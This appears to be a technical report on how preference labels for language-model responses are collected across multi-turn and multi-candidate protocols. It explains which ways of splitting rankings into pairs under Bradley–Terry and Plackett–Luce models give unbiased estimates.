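# Analysing preference data from multi-turn conversations and from more than two candidate responses

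## What does a pairwise preference label record, and what does its usual analysis assume?

Preference data are records of people's judgements about which of several language-model responses to a prompt is better. For many requests, such as advice, a poem or a meeting summary, nobody can write down a rule that separates good responses from bad ones, but people can usually tell which of two responses they prefer. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of these judgements to train and rank models, and researchers study them to find out what people like.

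The basic unit of preference data is the pairwise label, a record that one person preferred one of two candidate responses to the same prompt. For example, someone asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One response says yes, the other says it depends on what you believe about sandwiches, and the person clicks on the first. The dataset then stores the prompt, the two responses and a single bit for which one the person chose.

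This one-bit label leaves out a good deal. Annotators often give more detail, such as a mark on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before training, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winner may also be a bad response. If both candidates are wrong, the label records which error the annotator minded less.

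### How a preference dataset comes about

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, whose aim is to discover which features of a response people reward, write the process as a product of three distributions:

Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the candidate responses, and y is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if the person prefers B. The factors follow the order of events. A prompt arrives, often from the annotator, then one or more models generate two candidates for it, and a person labels the pair.

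The middle factor is easy to overlook, and it limits what can be learned from the labels. If both candidates are equally formal in every pair, no amount of labelling will show whether people like formality. Movva and colleagues describe two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's candidates came from 21 models at settings that make the output more random, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted for four candidates with "diverse values", and its pairs differ more in what they recommend. An analyst who didn't know this might attribute a difference between the two sets of labels to the annotators when it came from the candidates.

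### Utility and the Bradley–Terry model

Most of the statistical work concerns the third factor, the probability of the label given the prompt and the pair. The usual approach attaches to each response a utility, a number that is higher the more likely people are to prefer the response. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links utilities to labels. In its oldest form each item has a positive strength s, and A wins with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as e^u, where u is the utility, gives

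P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds of preferring A equal the utility gap. If the gap is 0.69, the odds are about 2:1, since e^0.69 is about 2, and A should win two comparisons in three. If the gap is zero, A should win half the time. Public leaderboards often report the gap on a scale borrowed from chess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that 400 points on this scale correspond to odds of about 10:1. Odds of 2:1 therefore correspond to about 120 points.

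The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction, and a utility of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also implies that odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at 2:1 and B to C at 2:1, the model requires that they prefer A to C at 4:1, but people's actual preferences need not follow this rule.

The model also does not distinguish indecision within each person from disagreement between people. Odds of 2:1 may mean that every person would choose A two times out of three, or that two thirds of people firmly prefer A and one third firmly prefer B. The difference does not affect predictions of the next label from a stranger, but it matters a lot to an analyst with ten labels from one person, because in the second case nine of the ten add almost nothing.

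### Fitting utilities is logistic regression

A reward model is a model, usually an adapted language model, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number as its estimate of the utility. Developers fit it by making the observed labels as probable as possible. For one label with chosen response c and rejected response r, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(u_c − u_r)

With a gap of 0.69 in favour of A, the predicted probability of a label for A is 2/3. A label for A therefore has a loss of −log(2/3), about 0.41, and a label for B has a loss of −log(1/3), about 1.10. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the label. This is 1/3 for a label for A, which widens the gap during fitting, and 2/3 for a label for B, which narrows it. If two thirds of the labels favour A, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 0.69.

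This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training in these terms. The three main uses of preference data all rely on the same regression, but each substitutes something different for the utility.

In training, the utility is the output of the reward model. The developer then uses the language model to generate new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

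When the goal is to rank language models, each model is assigned a single constant utility. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) is a public website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site ranked more than 50 models from about 240,000 votes by estimating a Bradley–Terry coefficient for each model. Arena's *FAQ* gives the same method today.

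When the goal is to describe preferences, analysts model a response's utility as a weighted sum of features such as length, formatting or refusal, and report the weights. Using this approach, Movva and colleagues found that refusing the request lowers a response's chance of winning on Arena by 31 percentage points, with length held constant.

### The two assumptions

All of this assumes that each sample contains exactly two candidates and that the samples are independent, meaning that one label carries no information about the errors in another. Independence allows an analyst to multiply the probabilities of the labels, or equivalently add the losses, and then infer the precision of the result from the number of labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, with the gloss "no annotator effects", and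 acknowledges that these assumptions are often violated in practice.

The violation can be large. Chiang and colleagues list one Anthropic dataset in which 338,704 conversations come from 143 people, an average of more than 2,300 each. The problem is much smaller in Arena's data, where 243,329 conversations come from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. But the site invites visitors to vote as often as they like, so some users surely contributed far more than the average. Analysts may not be able to check. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* treats every Arena vote as coming from a separate user because the votes it uses carry no voter identity.

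Movva and colleagues state both assumptions in a footnote and add that the formulation "naturally extends to more candidates and to interdependent samples". This is true of the factorisation. With K candidates, the middle term becomes Pr(r_1, …, r_K | p), and y names a winner or a whole ranking. With several turns (a turn is one user message and the response to it), the factorisation becomes a product over turns of the same three terms, each conditional on the history, meaning everything that came before in the conversation. If the conditioning includes earlier labels and anything else that links the turns, both extensions are identities of probability theory. They don't help with estimation because they hold for any process.

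Logistic regression requires a yes-or-no outcome. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways and form six pairs, so the analyst has to choose which pairs to include. For PRISM, where annotators compared up to four models, Movva and colleagues kept only the pair of top and bottom responses, treated the other pairs as ties, and left those out of the regression. This is a reasonable shortcut for finding which features matter, but the factorisation does not show how it affects the estimates.

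Conversations raise a different difficulty because the labels from different turns are related. Lambert notes that when people judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the response they chose, so each label helps determine the next prompt. The same person also labels all the turns, with the same tastes and growing impatience. The formula does not include those tastes. If an analyst multiplies the turn-by-turn terms without conditioning on them, the estimates may still be sensible, but the error bars are no longer justified.

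### A wrong answer and an overconfident one

Getting these assumptions wrong can do two kinds of harm, and they call for different remedies.

The estimate may be biased, which is to say centred on the wrong value. Suppose three responses have strengths 2, 1 and 1, people rank them by repeatedly picking the best of those remaining (the Plackett–Luce model), and the analyst keeps only the top-against-bottom pair from each ranking. The odds between the first response and the second then come out at 3:1 instead of 2:1.[^]

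The first response comes top and the second bottom with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the reverse happens with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, which gives a ratio of 3:1. Collecting a million more rankings would only make the analyst more certain of that ratio.

The estimate may also be fine but its uncertainty understated. If 100 people split 58 to 42 in favour of A, the 95% interval for A's share runs from about 48% to 68%. This includes 50%, so the result could be chance. If each person casts the same vote four times and an analyst treats the 400 votes as independent, the interval shrinks to about 53% to 63%. The estimate is still 58%, but A now looks like a clear winner because the interval excludes 50%.

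The second harm can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined language-model tests in which several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one test, 1.9 times on another and 3 times on a third. The same mechanism applies to preference labels, but these ratios come from test scores and do not carry over.

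A dataset can have both problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) uses chat logs to estimate how often users leave after a model refuses a request, and some users appear in the logs many times. Kireyev notes that grouping the conversations by user corrects the standard errors but does not address interference, where what happens in one conversation changes how the user behaves in another.

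### What the fitted utilities mean when the model is wrong

An estimate can be biased only if there is a true value, and if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are no true utilities. The regression still returns numbers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probabilities and the fitted ones. This divergence is zero only when the two agree, and the average weights each pair by how often the data compare it. With enough data, the fit therefore approaches the Bradley–Terry model that is closest to the true probabilities by this average, which depends on which comparisons were collected.

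That choice can greatly change the model's predictions even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each at 2:1. If the data include equal numbers of all three comparisons, the fitted utilities are equal and the model predicts even odds for every pair. If the data include no comparisons of C with A, the model fits the remaining data perfectly and predicts that people prefer A to C at 4:1, although they actually prefer C to A at 2:1.

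Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16 artificial items. They trained on choices that followed the model and, separately, on choices altered to violate the model without changing its closest fit. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model and from 10.2 to 6.6 when they violated it. The utilities approached the same target in both cases. The error for the altered choices was still falling slowly at the largest sample, so the experiment does not show where it would level off, but the theory implies that it would do so above zero.

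One sufficient condition for the model to be right is that the winning and losing responses are statistically independent given the prompt. A dataset whose preferred responses are edited versions of the rejected ones breaks this condition badly, and Pukdee and colleagues treat such data as a warning sign. The condition concerns the two responses within a single label, but their analysis also assumes that different labels are independent of each other.

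Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability of appearing. This estimates what the result would be if all pairs were equally common. They also use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry curve is wrong. In their standard form, however, these errors treat votes as independent, so they don't account for correlation between votes from the same person. The introductory example that LMArena published with Arena-Rank, the software behind its leaderboards, loads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. Those columns don't identify the person or the conversation, so nobody could group the votes by either.

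## How are labels collected from several candidates and over several turns?

The designers of a preference dataset decide how many candidate responses a person sees at once, what the person does with them, and how the conversation continues. These decisions determine which labels depend on each other. An analyst can account for that dependence only if the public release includes the necessary fields.

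In this report, a choice event is one act of judging a set of candidates, whether the person picks a winner, ranks the whole set or scores each response. A choice event with two candidates yields one pairwise label, but one with four can yield as many as six, which causes much of the confusion about how large these datasets are.

### Judging each turn as it comes

The simplest design repeats a pairwise comparison at each model turn. To build HH-RLHF, a dataset for training assistants to be helpful and harmless, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its models. At each model turn, the worker saw two responses and chose one to continue the conversation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a typical conversation had about four such comparisons.

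Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better response, so their conversations tended to improve. Workers on the "red-teaming" task, who were trying to provoke harmful output, chose the more harmful response, so their conversations tended to get worse. By the fourth turn of a red-teaming conversation, a worker is therefore comparing two replies that follow the more harmful responses they chose earlier. Bai and colleagues believe this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to let conversations move in the better direction.

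At one point, about 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Workers also rated how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to leave out the weakest preferences. They weighted the rest equally, so the dataset has no ties.

PRISM collects more candidate replies in the first turn. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each for six conversations. The participant wrote an opening message and received replies from up to four different models, excluding any that failed or took more than 30 seconds. The participant then rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

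The model with the top-rated reply supplied both candidates at every later turn. If two models tied for the top, one was chosen at random. Participants had to continue for at least one more turn, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns.

A single opening judgement therefore determines which model the participant rates for the rest of the conversation. Later turns compare two samples from that model rather than different models, and these samples resemble each other more than the opening replies do. Later ratings are also subject to a selection effect, because a model receives them only from people who had just preferred it to the others. Its average over later turns is therefore not comparable with its average over opening turns.

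*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset for which annotators in five countries chose one of four responses at every turn of conversations lasting two to four turns. The candidates were deliberately diverse, except for one default answer in the opening set. The annotators did not rank or score the candidates, so we don't know how they would have ordered the three rejected responses.

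About 69% of these conversations begin with a prompt from a prepared list, and for 2,582 prompts at least ten people judged the same set of candidates. This overlap shows directly how much people disagree about the same responses. It also makes labels from otherwise unrelated people dependent, because an unusually good answer among the four will affect all of their labels.

### A different person at every step

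In each of these three datasets, one person writes the messages and judges the replies. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, split this work among more than 13,000 people. Each volunteer did one small task at a time: writing an opening message, replying as the assistant, replying as the user, or ranking assistant replies to the same message (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*).

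The result is a tree in which a message can have several replies, each reply can have its own continuation, and any path down from the first message is a valid conversation. Volunteers can continue a reply that others ranked low, so no single person's preferences determine the whole tree. But labels within a tree are still related, since two rankings on the same branch share the early part of the conversation.

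Several volunteers ranked each set of replies independently. Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also known as ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the rule counts how many volunteers preferred each one. It then accepts the majorities from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

Suppose two volunteers rank A above B above C, and a third ranks B above A above C. All three put A and B above C, and A beats B by two to one. These majorities don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. The release contains only the merged ranks, so it doesn't show that the third volunteer disagreed, or that A's win over B was narrower than B's unanimous win over C. This is a serious loss for anyone fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that one response will be preferred to another.

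OpenAssistant had several volunteers annotate each prompt in 2023, but the merging hid this. That explains why Zhang and colleagues present Community Alignment as the first preference dataset with several annotators per prompt.

### One vote for a whole conversation

All the labels so far are turn-level labels, which are preferences between responses to the same history. Arenas can also produce conversation-level labels, which are preferences between two whole conversations. In Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, two anonymous models answer the user's prompt side by side, and the user can continue both conversations before voting. From the second turn on, each model's history contains its own earlier replies, so a vote no longer compares responses to the same history and is a conversation-level label.

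Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found that most votes came after a single turn, with only 15,552 of 137,293 (about 11%) coming later. In 15,357 cases the conversation continued after the vote, so the final transcript includes text that did not exist when the user voted. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore cut each transcript off at the vote.

In May 2025, Arena, the site behind the best-known leaderboard, changed what happens after each vote. The site now reveals the two models, draws a new pair and lets the user ask a follow-up question (LMArena, 2025). Both new models receive the winning reply as part of their conversation history. After a tie, or a vote that both replies were bad, each new model receives the previous reply from its own side.

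A model can therefore win or lose on how well it continues another model's text. LMArena calls the whole run an evaluation session, numbers the votes within it, and counts every vote towards the leaderboard. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but the numbers go up to 118.

Two research datasets collect labels both from several candidates and over several turns. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned after two years. In each of four trials, a participant wrote an opening message and chose the best of four replies. The participant then continued talking to all four models in parallel for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated the four transcripts. The opening choice compares replies to the same message, but by the final ranking the participant may have asked each model different things and spent more turns on one than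 on another.

In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play both user and assistant in conversations that mix text and images. Starting from 15,604 seed questions, the agents wrote several follow-up questions and several answers at each step, forming a tree. Crowdworkers then assessed single turns on four criteria, such as text quality, and whole conversations on five, such as awareness of context. Their labels influenced which branches Chen and colleagues kept, so the remaining conversations are a selected group. The labels did not influence what the simulated user wrote.

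### The protocols side by side

| Dataset | Candidates per choice event | Form of the answer | Turns | What continues the conversation | Identifiers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | Winner | About 4 comparisons per conversation | The chosen response | Neither |
| PRISM | Up to 4, then 2 | Rating of each response | 2 or more, 3.4 on average | The model rated highest at the opening | Annotator and conversation |
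| Community Alignment | 4 | Winner | 2 to 4 | The annotator's next prompt | Annotator and conversation |
| OpenAssistant | 2 or more | Ranking, merged across people | Varies by branch | Any reply in the tree | Tree, but not who ranked |
| Compar:IA | 2 | Winner or tie | 1 or more before a vote | Each model's own replies | Conversation only |
| Arena since May 2025 | 2 | Winner, tie or both bad | 1 or more votes per session | The winning reply, given to two new models | Session only |
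| PRISM-X | 4 | Winner at the opening, then rankings and ratings | About 5 | All four models, in parallel | Annotator and conversation |
| InterMT | 2 to 4 answers kept per question | Scores and pairwise comparisons | 5 or more in 42% of conversations | Simulated follow-up questions | Unclear |

The last column limits what an analyst can correct for. PRISM and Community Alignment let an analyst group labels by person, conversation or both. With HH-RLHF, an analyst can try to rebuild the conversations by matching texts with the same opening, but the text doesn't identify the worker who wrote it.

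Arena's releases have changed in how they identify voters. In its first three months, the site gathered about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses, according to *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) by LMSYS, the group that launched Arena. Each of the 33,000 conversations in LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations* dataset came with an anonymised user ID. The main fields that LMArena lists for its 2025 release include a session identifier but no user identifier. With these fields, an analyst can group the votes within a session, assuming one person cast them all, but cannot tell when that person returns in a later session.

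### One conversation under two protocols

Suppose an annotator has a conversation of three turns. She first asks whether she should lend her brother money, then adds that he never repaid the last loan, and finally asks for a draft of a message turning him down.

Under Community Alignment's protocol, an annotator picks one of four candidate responses at each turn, so a three-turn conversation produces three choices. Each choice shows that she preferred one response to three others. Splitting the choices into pairs therefore gives nine pairwise labels. The other nine pairs, each made up of two rejected responses from the same turn, remain unlabelled.

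Under PRISM's protocol, an annotator rates four responses at the opening turn and two at each later turn. A three-turn conversation therefore produces three choice events and eight ratings. If no two scores within a turn are equal, the opening ratings order six pairs of responses and each later turn orders one more, for a total of eight pairs.

Community Alignment's nine pairs come equally from the three turns, whereas six of PRISM's eight come from the opening turn. An analyst who gives every pair the same weight will therefore give the opening turn a third of the influence in Community Alignment and three quarters in PRISM. Nobody chose these weights, which follow from the number of candidates on the screen.

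The same conversation would produce three choice events and three pairs in HH-RLHF's interface, but a single pair on Compar:IA if she voted only at the end.

The form of the answer also changes the number of pairs. In one record from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, as displayed by Hugging Face, a person ranked four candidates as "A>B>C=D", which gives five ordered pairs and a tie. The same person ranked the four candidates twice, once under the heading "personal" and once under "world". Counting both rankings would give ten ordered pairs from one person and one set of responses.

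### What the published totals count

Zhang and colleagues list 169,352 "total comparisons" for HH-RLHF, 27,172 for PRISM and 233,319 for Community Alignment. The PRISM figure counts what Kirk and colleagues call interactions, each of which is one human message with its set of responses. Community Alignment has 90,256 conversations and averages 2.6 comparisons per conversation, which is consistent with one comparison per turn. A comparison in this list is therefore one choice from a set of responses, and only in HH-RLHF is that set always a pair.

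The relative sizes of the datasets depend heavily on the unit counted. Community Alignment has 1.4 times as many choice events as HH-RLHF, but each of its choices yields three pairs, so it has about 700,000 pairs, four times as many as HH-RLHF. It has 8.6 times as many choice events as PRISM but only 2.4 times as many annotators (3,603 against 1,500). The median annotator made 67 choices in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, so much of the extra data comes from collecting more labels per person.

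PRISM's own total could be far higher. Its 8,011 opening turns could supply six pairs each and its 19,161 later turns one each, for a maximum of about 67,000 pairs. Kirk and colleagues also report 68,371 "utterances", but these are single ratings, and the two numbers are close only by coincidence.

Other totals need similar care:

- LMArena describes its 2025 release as 140,000 conversations, but each row is one vote. If 70% of those votes are the first in their session, as in the data LMArena analysed, there are about 98,000 sessions.
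- Compar:IA's release has 641,277 rows, one per turn. Zilinskas and colleagues got from there to 137,293 votes by keeping French conversations with a clear winner, and only the last such vote in each.
- OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages carry 461,292 "quality ratings", which are marks for individual messages and not comparisons. Of its 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of an opening message with no reply, and only 10,968 are complete.
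- InterMT's 32,459 annotations appear in the same paper as "preference pairs" and as "sets" of annotations on several criteria, so one of them may hold several labels.
- PRISM-X has 8,473 conversations because each trial counts as four, one per model. Its 67,821 judgements come to eight per conversation, which matches the eight measures in the study (two opening choices, two rankings, three ratings and a price). If so, one click on the best of four replies counts as four judgements.

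The same check corrects a number from the previous section. Chiang and colleagues report 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice the 169,352 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report. HH-RLHF stores each comparison as two full texts, one ending in the chosen response and the other in the rejected one, so the larger figure almost certainly comes from counting each text as a conversation. At about four comparisons per conversation, the true number of conversations is nearer 42,000. With 143 workers, the average worker then contributed about 1,200 labels from about 300 conversations, rather than about 2,400 separate conversations. The number of workers is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give 115 and the dataset has no worker identifiers to check either count.

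## When can a choice or ranking among several responses be split into pairs without bias?

The logistic regression behind most reward models and leaderboards takes only pairwise labels, so analysts split choices and rankings into pairs, which statisticians call rank breaking. Depending on which pairs they keep, the estimated utilities can be consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the data grow, or can remain biased however much data there is.

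### How the Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking

A splitting can be biased only relative to some account of how people rank. The usual account is the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person repeatedly picks the best of the responses that remain. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its weight, e^u, divided by the total weight of the responses still available. If u_1 is the utility of the response in first place, u_2 of the one in second place and so on, the probability of a ranking of K responses is

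P(ranking) = ∏ e^(u_t) / (e^(u_t) + e^(u_(t+1)) + … + e^(u_K)), for t = 1 to K − 1

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) explains how the formula also covers partial rankings. If a person names only a winner, the probability of their answer is the first factor. If they rank only their top two, it is the product of the first two factors.

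In the earlier example of three responses with weights 2, 1 and 1, now called i, j and k, the true odds of i over j are 2:1. To produce the ranking i, j, k, a person first picks i from all three, with probability 2/4, and then picks j over k, with probability 1/2, so the ranking has probability 1/4. The probabilities of the other five rankings are calculated the same way.

| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
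|---|---|---|---|
| i, j, k | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| i, k, j | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| j, i, k | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| k, i, j | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| j, k, i | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| k, j, i | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

### Four ways to split it

An analyst can keep all the pairs from a ranking, only those that include the winner, only those in adjacent places, or only the pair of best and worst. Under each rule, the odds of i over j are the sum over the rankings in which the rule produces a label for i over j, divided by the same sum for j over i.

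| Pairs kept | Rankings giving i over j | Rankings giving j over i | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | ijk, ikj, kij: 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 0.667 | jik, jki, kji: 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 0.333 | 2:1 |
| Winner against each loser | ijk, ikj: 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | jik, jki: 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.25 | 2:1 |
| Adjacent places | ijk, kij: 1/4 + 1/6 = 0.417 | jik, kji: 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.25 | 1.67:1 |
| Best against worst | ikj: 0.25 | jki: 0.083 | 3:1 |

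Keeping only adjacent pairs makes i look weaker than it is, and keeping only the best-against-worst pair makes it look stronger. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem. With best-against-worst pairs, i also beats k at 3:1, and j and k are even, so a Bradley–Terry model with weights 3, 1 and 1 for i, j and k fits the labels perfectly.

### Why choosing pairs by rank distorts the odds

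People pick i first twice as often as they pick j first. Keeping every pair that includes the winner preserves this 2:1 ratio. Pairing only the best response with the worst keeps a pair of i and j only when the loser also finishes last. When i wins, j finishes last half the time, because j and k are equally strong. When j wins, i finishes last only a third of the time, because i usually beats k. The odds of i beating j in the remaining pairs therefore rise from 2:1 to 3:1.

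Using only adjacent pairs biases the odds in the opposite direction. When j comes first, i is likely to come second, so the rule keeps two thirds of j's wins but only half of i's. The odds of i beating j are therefore 3:2 when the two come first and second. They are still the correct 2:1 when the two come second and third, and pooling both groups gives 5:3.

The size of the distortion depends on the other candidates. For weights a, b and c, best against worst gives the first candidate odds over the second of

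(a / b) × (a + c) / (b + c)

If k's weight were 8, the odds of i over j would come out at 2.2:1, and if it were 0.1, at 3.8:1. The bias grows with the number of candidates, K. When one response has weight 2 and all the others have weight 1, pairing best against worst gives odds of K:1, so true odds of 2:1 become 4:1 with four candidates and 5:1 with five.

### Which splittings are consistent

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, turned this reasoning into a test. A splitting rule is consistent if and only if, for every pair of candidates i and j, the odds of i ranking above j equal the ratio of i's weight to j's, counting only the rankings in which the rule would compare the two. Using all pairs passes the test, and so does comparing the candidate in any one place with every candidate below it. Using only adjacent pairs passes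 only if all the candidates have the same weight, in which case there is nothing to estimate. In simulations with ten items and up to 1,000 rankings, adjacent pairs gave larger errors than all pairs and ordered the items less accurately.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues used an estimator other than logistic regression. In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) found the exact condition for splitting rankings into pairs without bias, for a class of methods that includes the usual regression on pairs. The analyst must compare each place in the ranking with either every lower place or none of them, and must give those comparisons equal weight. Using only adjacent pairs breaks this condition because first place is compared with second but not with third. Comparing only the best response with the worst breaks it because first place is compared only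 with last.

Pairing the winner with one loser drawn at random introduces no bias, because every loser has the same chance of selection. In the example, this gives 1/4 against 1/8, so the ratio is still 2:1. An analyst may also drop or down-weight some pairs, for instance because the responses differ greatly in length, provided that the decision doesn't depend on which response won and the remaining pairs still link all the responses.

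Using all pairs works even though the labels are not independent (anyone who ranks i above j and j above k must also rank i above k). Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, attribute this to internal consistency, which means that if k is deleted from every ranking, i ranks above j as often as if people had seen only those two. Each label therefore has the right probability by itself, so ignoring the dependence does not bias the estimate, though it does affect its precision. Han and Xu also show that the utilities fitted by the regression make each item's predicted average rank equal its observed average rank. In the example, i's average rank is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/6 = 5/3. The Bradley–Terry prediction is 1 plus the chances that j and k each beat i, or 1 + 1/3 + 1/3, which is also 5/3.

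These results concern a fixed list of items that people rank repeatedly. A language model's response may appear in only one ranking, so a reward model has to learn from features that responses share. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cover this case for utilities that are a weighted sum of known features. They prove that splitting rankings into all pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, still converges on the right weights. The proof does not cover models whose features are also trained, which is the usual practice.

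All the guarantees for keeping only some of the pairs depend on the Plackett–Luce model, which is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each utility and sorting the results. Zhao and Xia's 2018 paper also treats bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, with a matching pairwise formula. With Gaussian noise, only using all pairs with equal weights is consistent, so pairing the winner with each loser fails. All pairs are the safer choice when full rankings exist, because the share of labels for i over j is then the share of people who ranked i above j, however they arrived at their rankings.

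Each ranking must also come from one person. OpenAssistant merges rankings from several people, which exaggerates preferences. If each of three people prefers A with probability 2/3, the majority prefers A with probability 20/27, so the odds rise from 2:1 to nearly 3:1 even before the merged ranking is split into pairs.

### Sparrow: the winner against every other option

DeepMind used a consistent splitting for its dialogue agent Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters saw two to five possible continuations of a conversation and picked the best. The researchers then paired the winner with each option the rater had not picked. Their own collections held 49,861 of these choices, which would yield about 121,000 pairs. Choices among four options made up 65% of the total but would supply 80% of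 the pairs.

They added a distractor to each pair, a response taken at random from elsewhere in the data, so that the reward model would learn to penalise irrelevant answers. They then trained the model to pick the winner out of the three. No rater had compared the distractor with the other two responses, but this should distort the odds between those two very little. A distractor never wins, so training pushes its utility far down, and the three-way formula then comes close to Bradley–Terry for the original pair.

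### When people reveal only part of a ranking

Someone may name a favourite and a least favourite and leave the rest unordered. Khetan and Oh (2016) study such data, which they call partial orders, in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. Splitting a partial order into every pair it contains, with equal weights, generally gives inconsistent estimates, even though the same rule works for full rankings.

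Suppose people name only the worst of the three candidates, and the analyst records that both of the others beat it. People name j as the worst with probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 and i with probability 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the recorded odds of i over j are 2.5:1. These odds are too high because the labels omit comparisons between the other two responses, which would have corrected them.

Khetan and Oh's remedy is to keep only the pairs between a separator and the responses below it. A separator is a response with at least one response below it and a known order relative to every other response. In their example, a person's choices imply that a beats b, c and d, that b beats c, that c and d both beat e, and that e beats f. This partial order contains 13 pairs, but only a and e are separators, so the analyst keeps only a's five wins and e's win over f. The analyst must drop the known preference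 for b over c because d's place relative to both is unknown.

Pairs that share a separator must have equal weight. Khetan and Oh recommend a weight of one divided by the number of responses ranked below the separator, so each of a's five pairs gets 1/5 and e's one pair gets 1. Any other positive weight for each separator would also give a consistent estimate, but this choice gives their tightest error bound. When someone picks one winner from four responses, as in Community Alignment, the winner is the only separator, so the choice splits into three equally weighted pairs, each matching the winner with one loser.

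The method requires that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the shape of the partial order be fixed in advance, for example by a form that asks everyone for their top two. In Khetan and Oh's simulations with sets of 128 items, their estimator's error kept shrinking as data accumulated, but the error of an estimator using the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not. They note, however, that with few rankings an inconsistent estimator can have the smaller error because its estimates vary less.

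### Ties

The Plackett–Luce model doesn't allow ties, because it assumes that someone always picks a single best response. Real interfaces often do allow them, and analysts commonly either drop the tied pair or count it as half a win for each side. Suppose 50 people prefer A, 25 prefer B and 25 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives A odds of 2:1, while counting half-wins gives 62.5 to 37.5, or 1.67:1. The first figure is the odds among people who had a preference, and the second is the odds among everyone if the undecided would have split evenly when forced to choose.

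Glaese and colleagues took the half-win approach, training Sparrow's reward model to give tied responses equal probability. Raters could also mark every response as bad. The researchers treated this as if there were one more response with a utility of zero, the average, so that training would push the bad responses below that level. Ordinary comparisons show only the differences between utilities, while this label also shows that the responses fall below the average.

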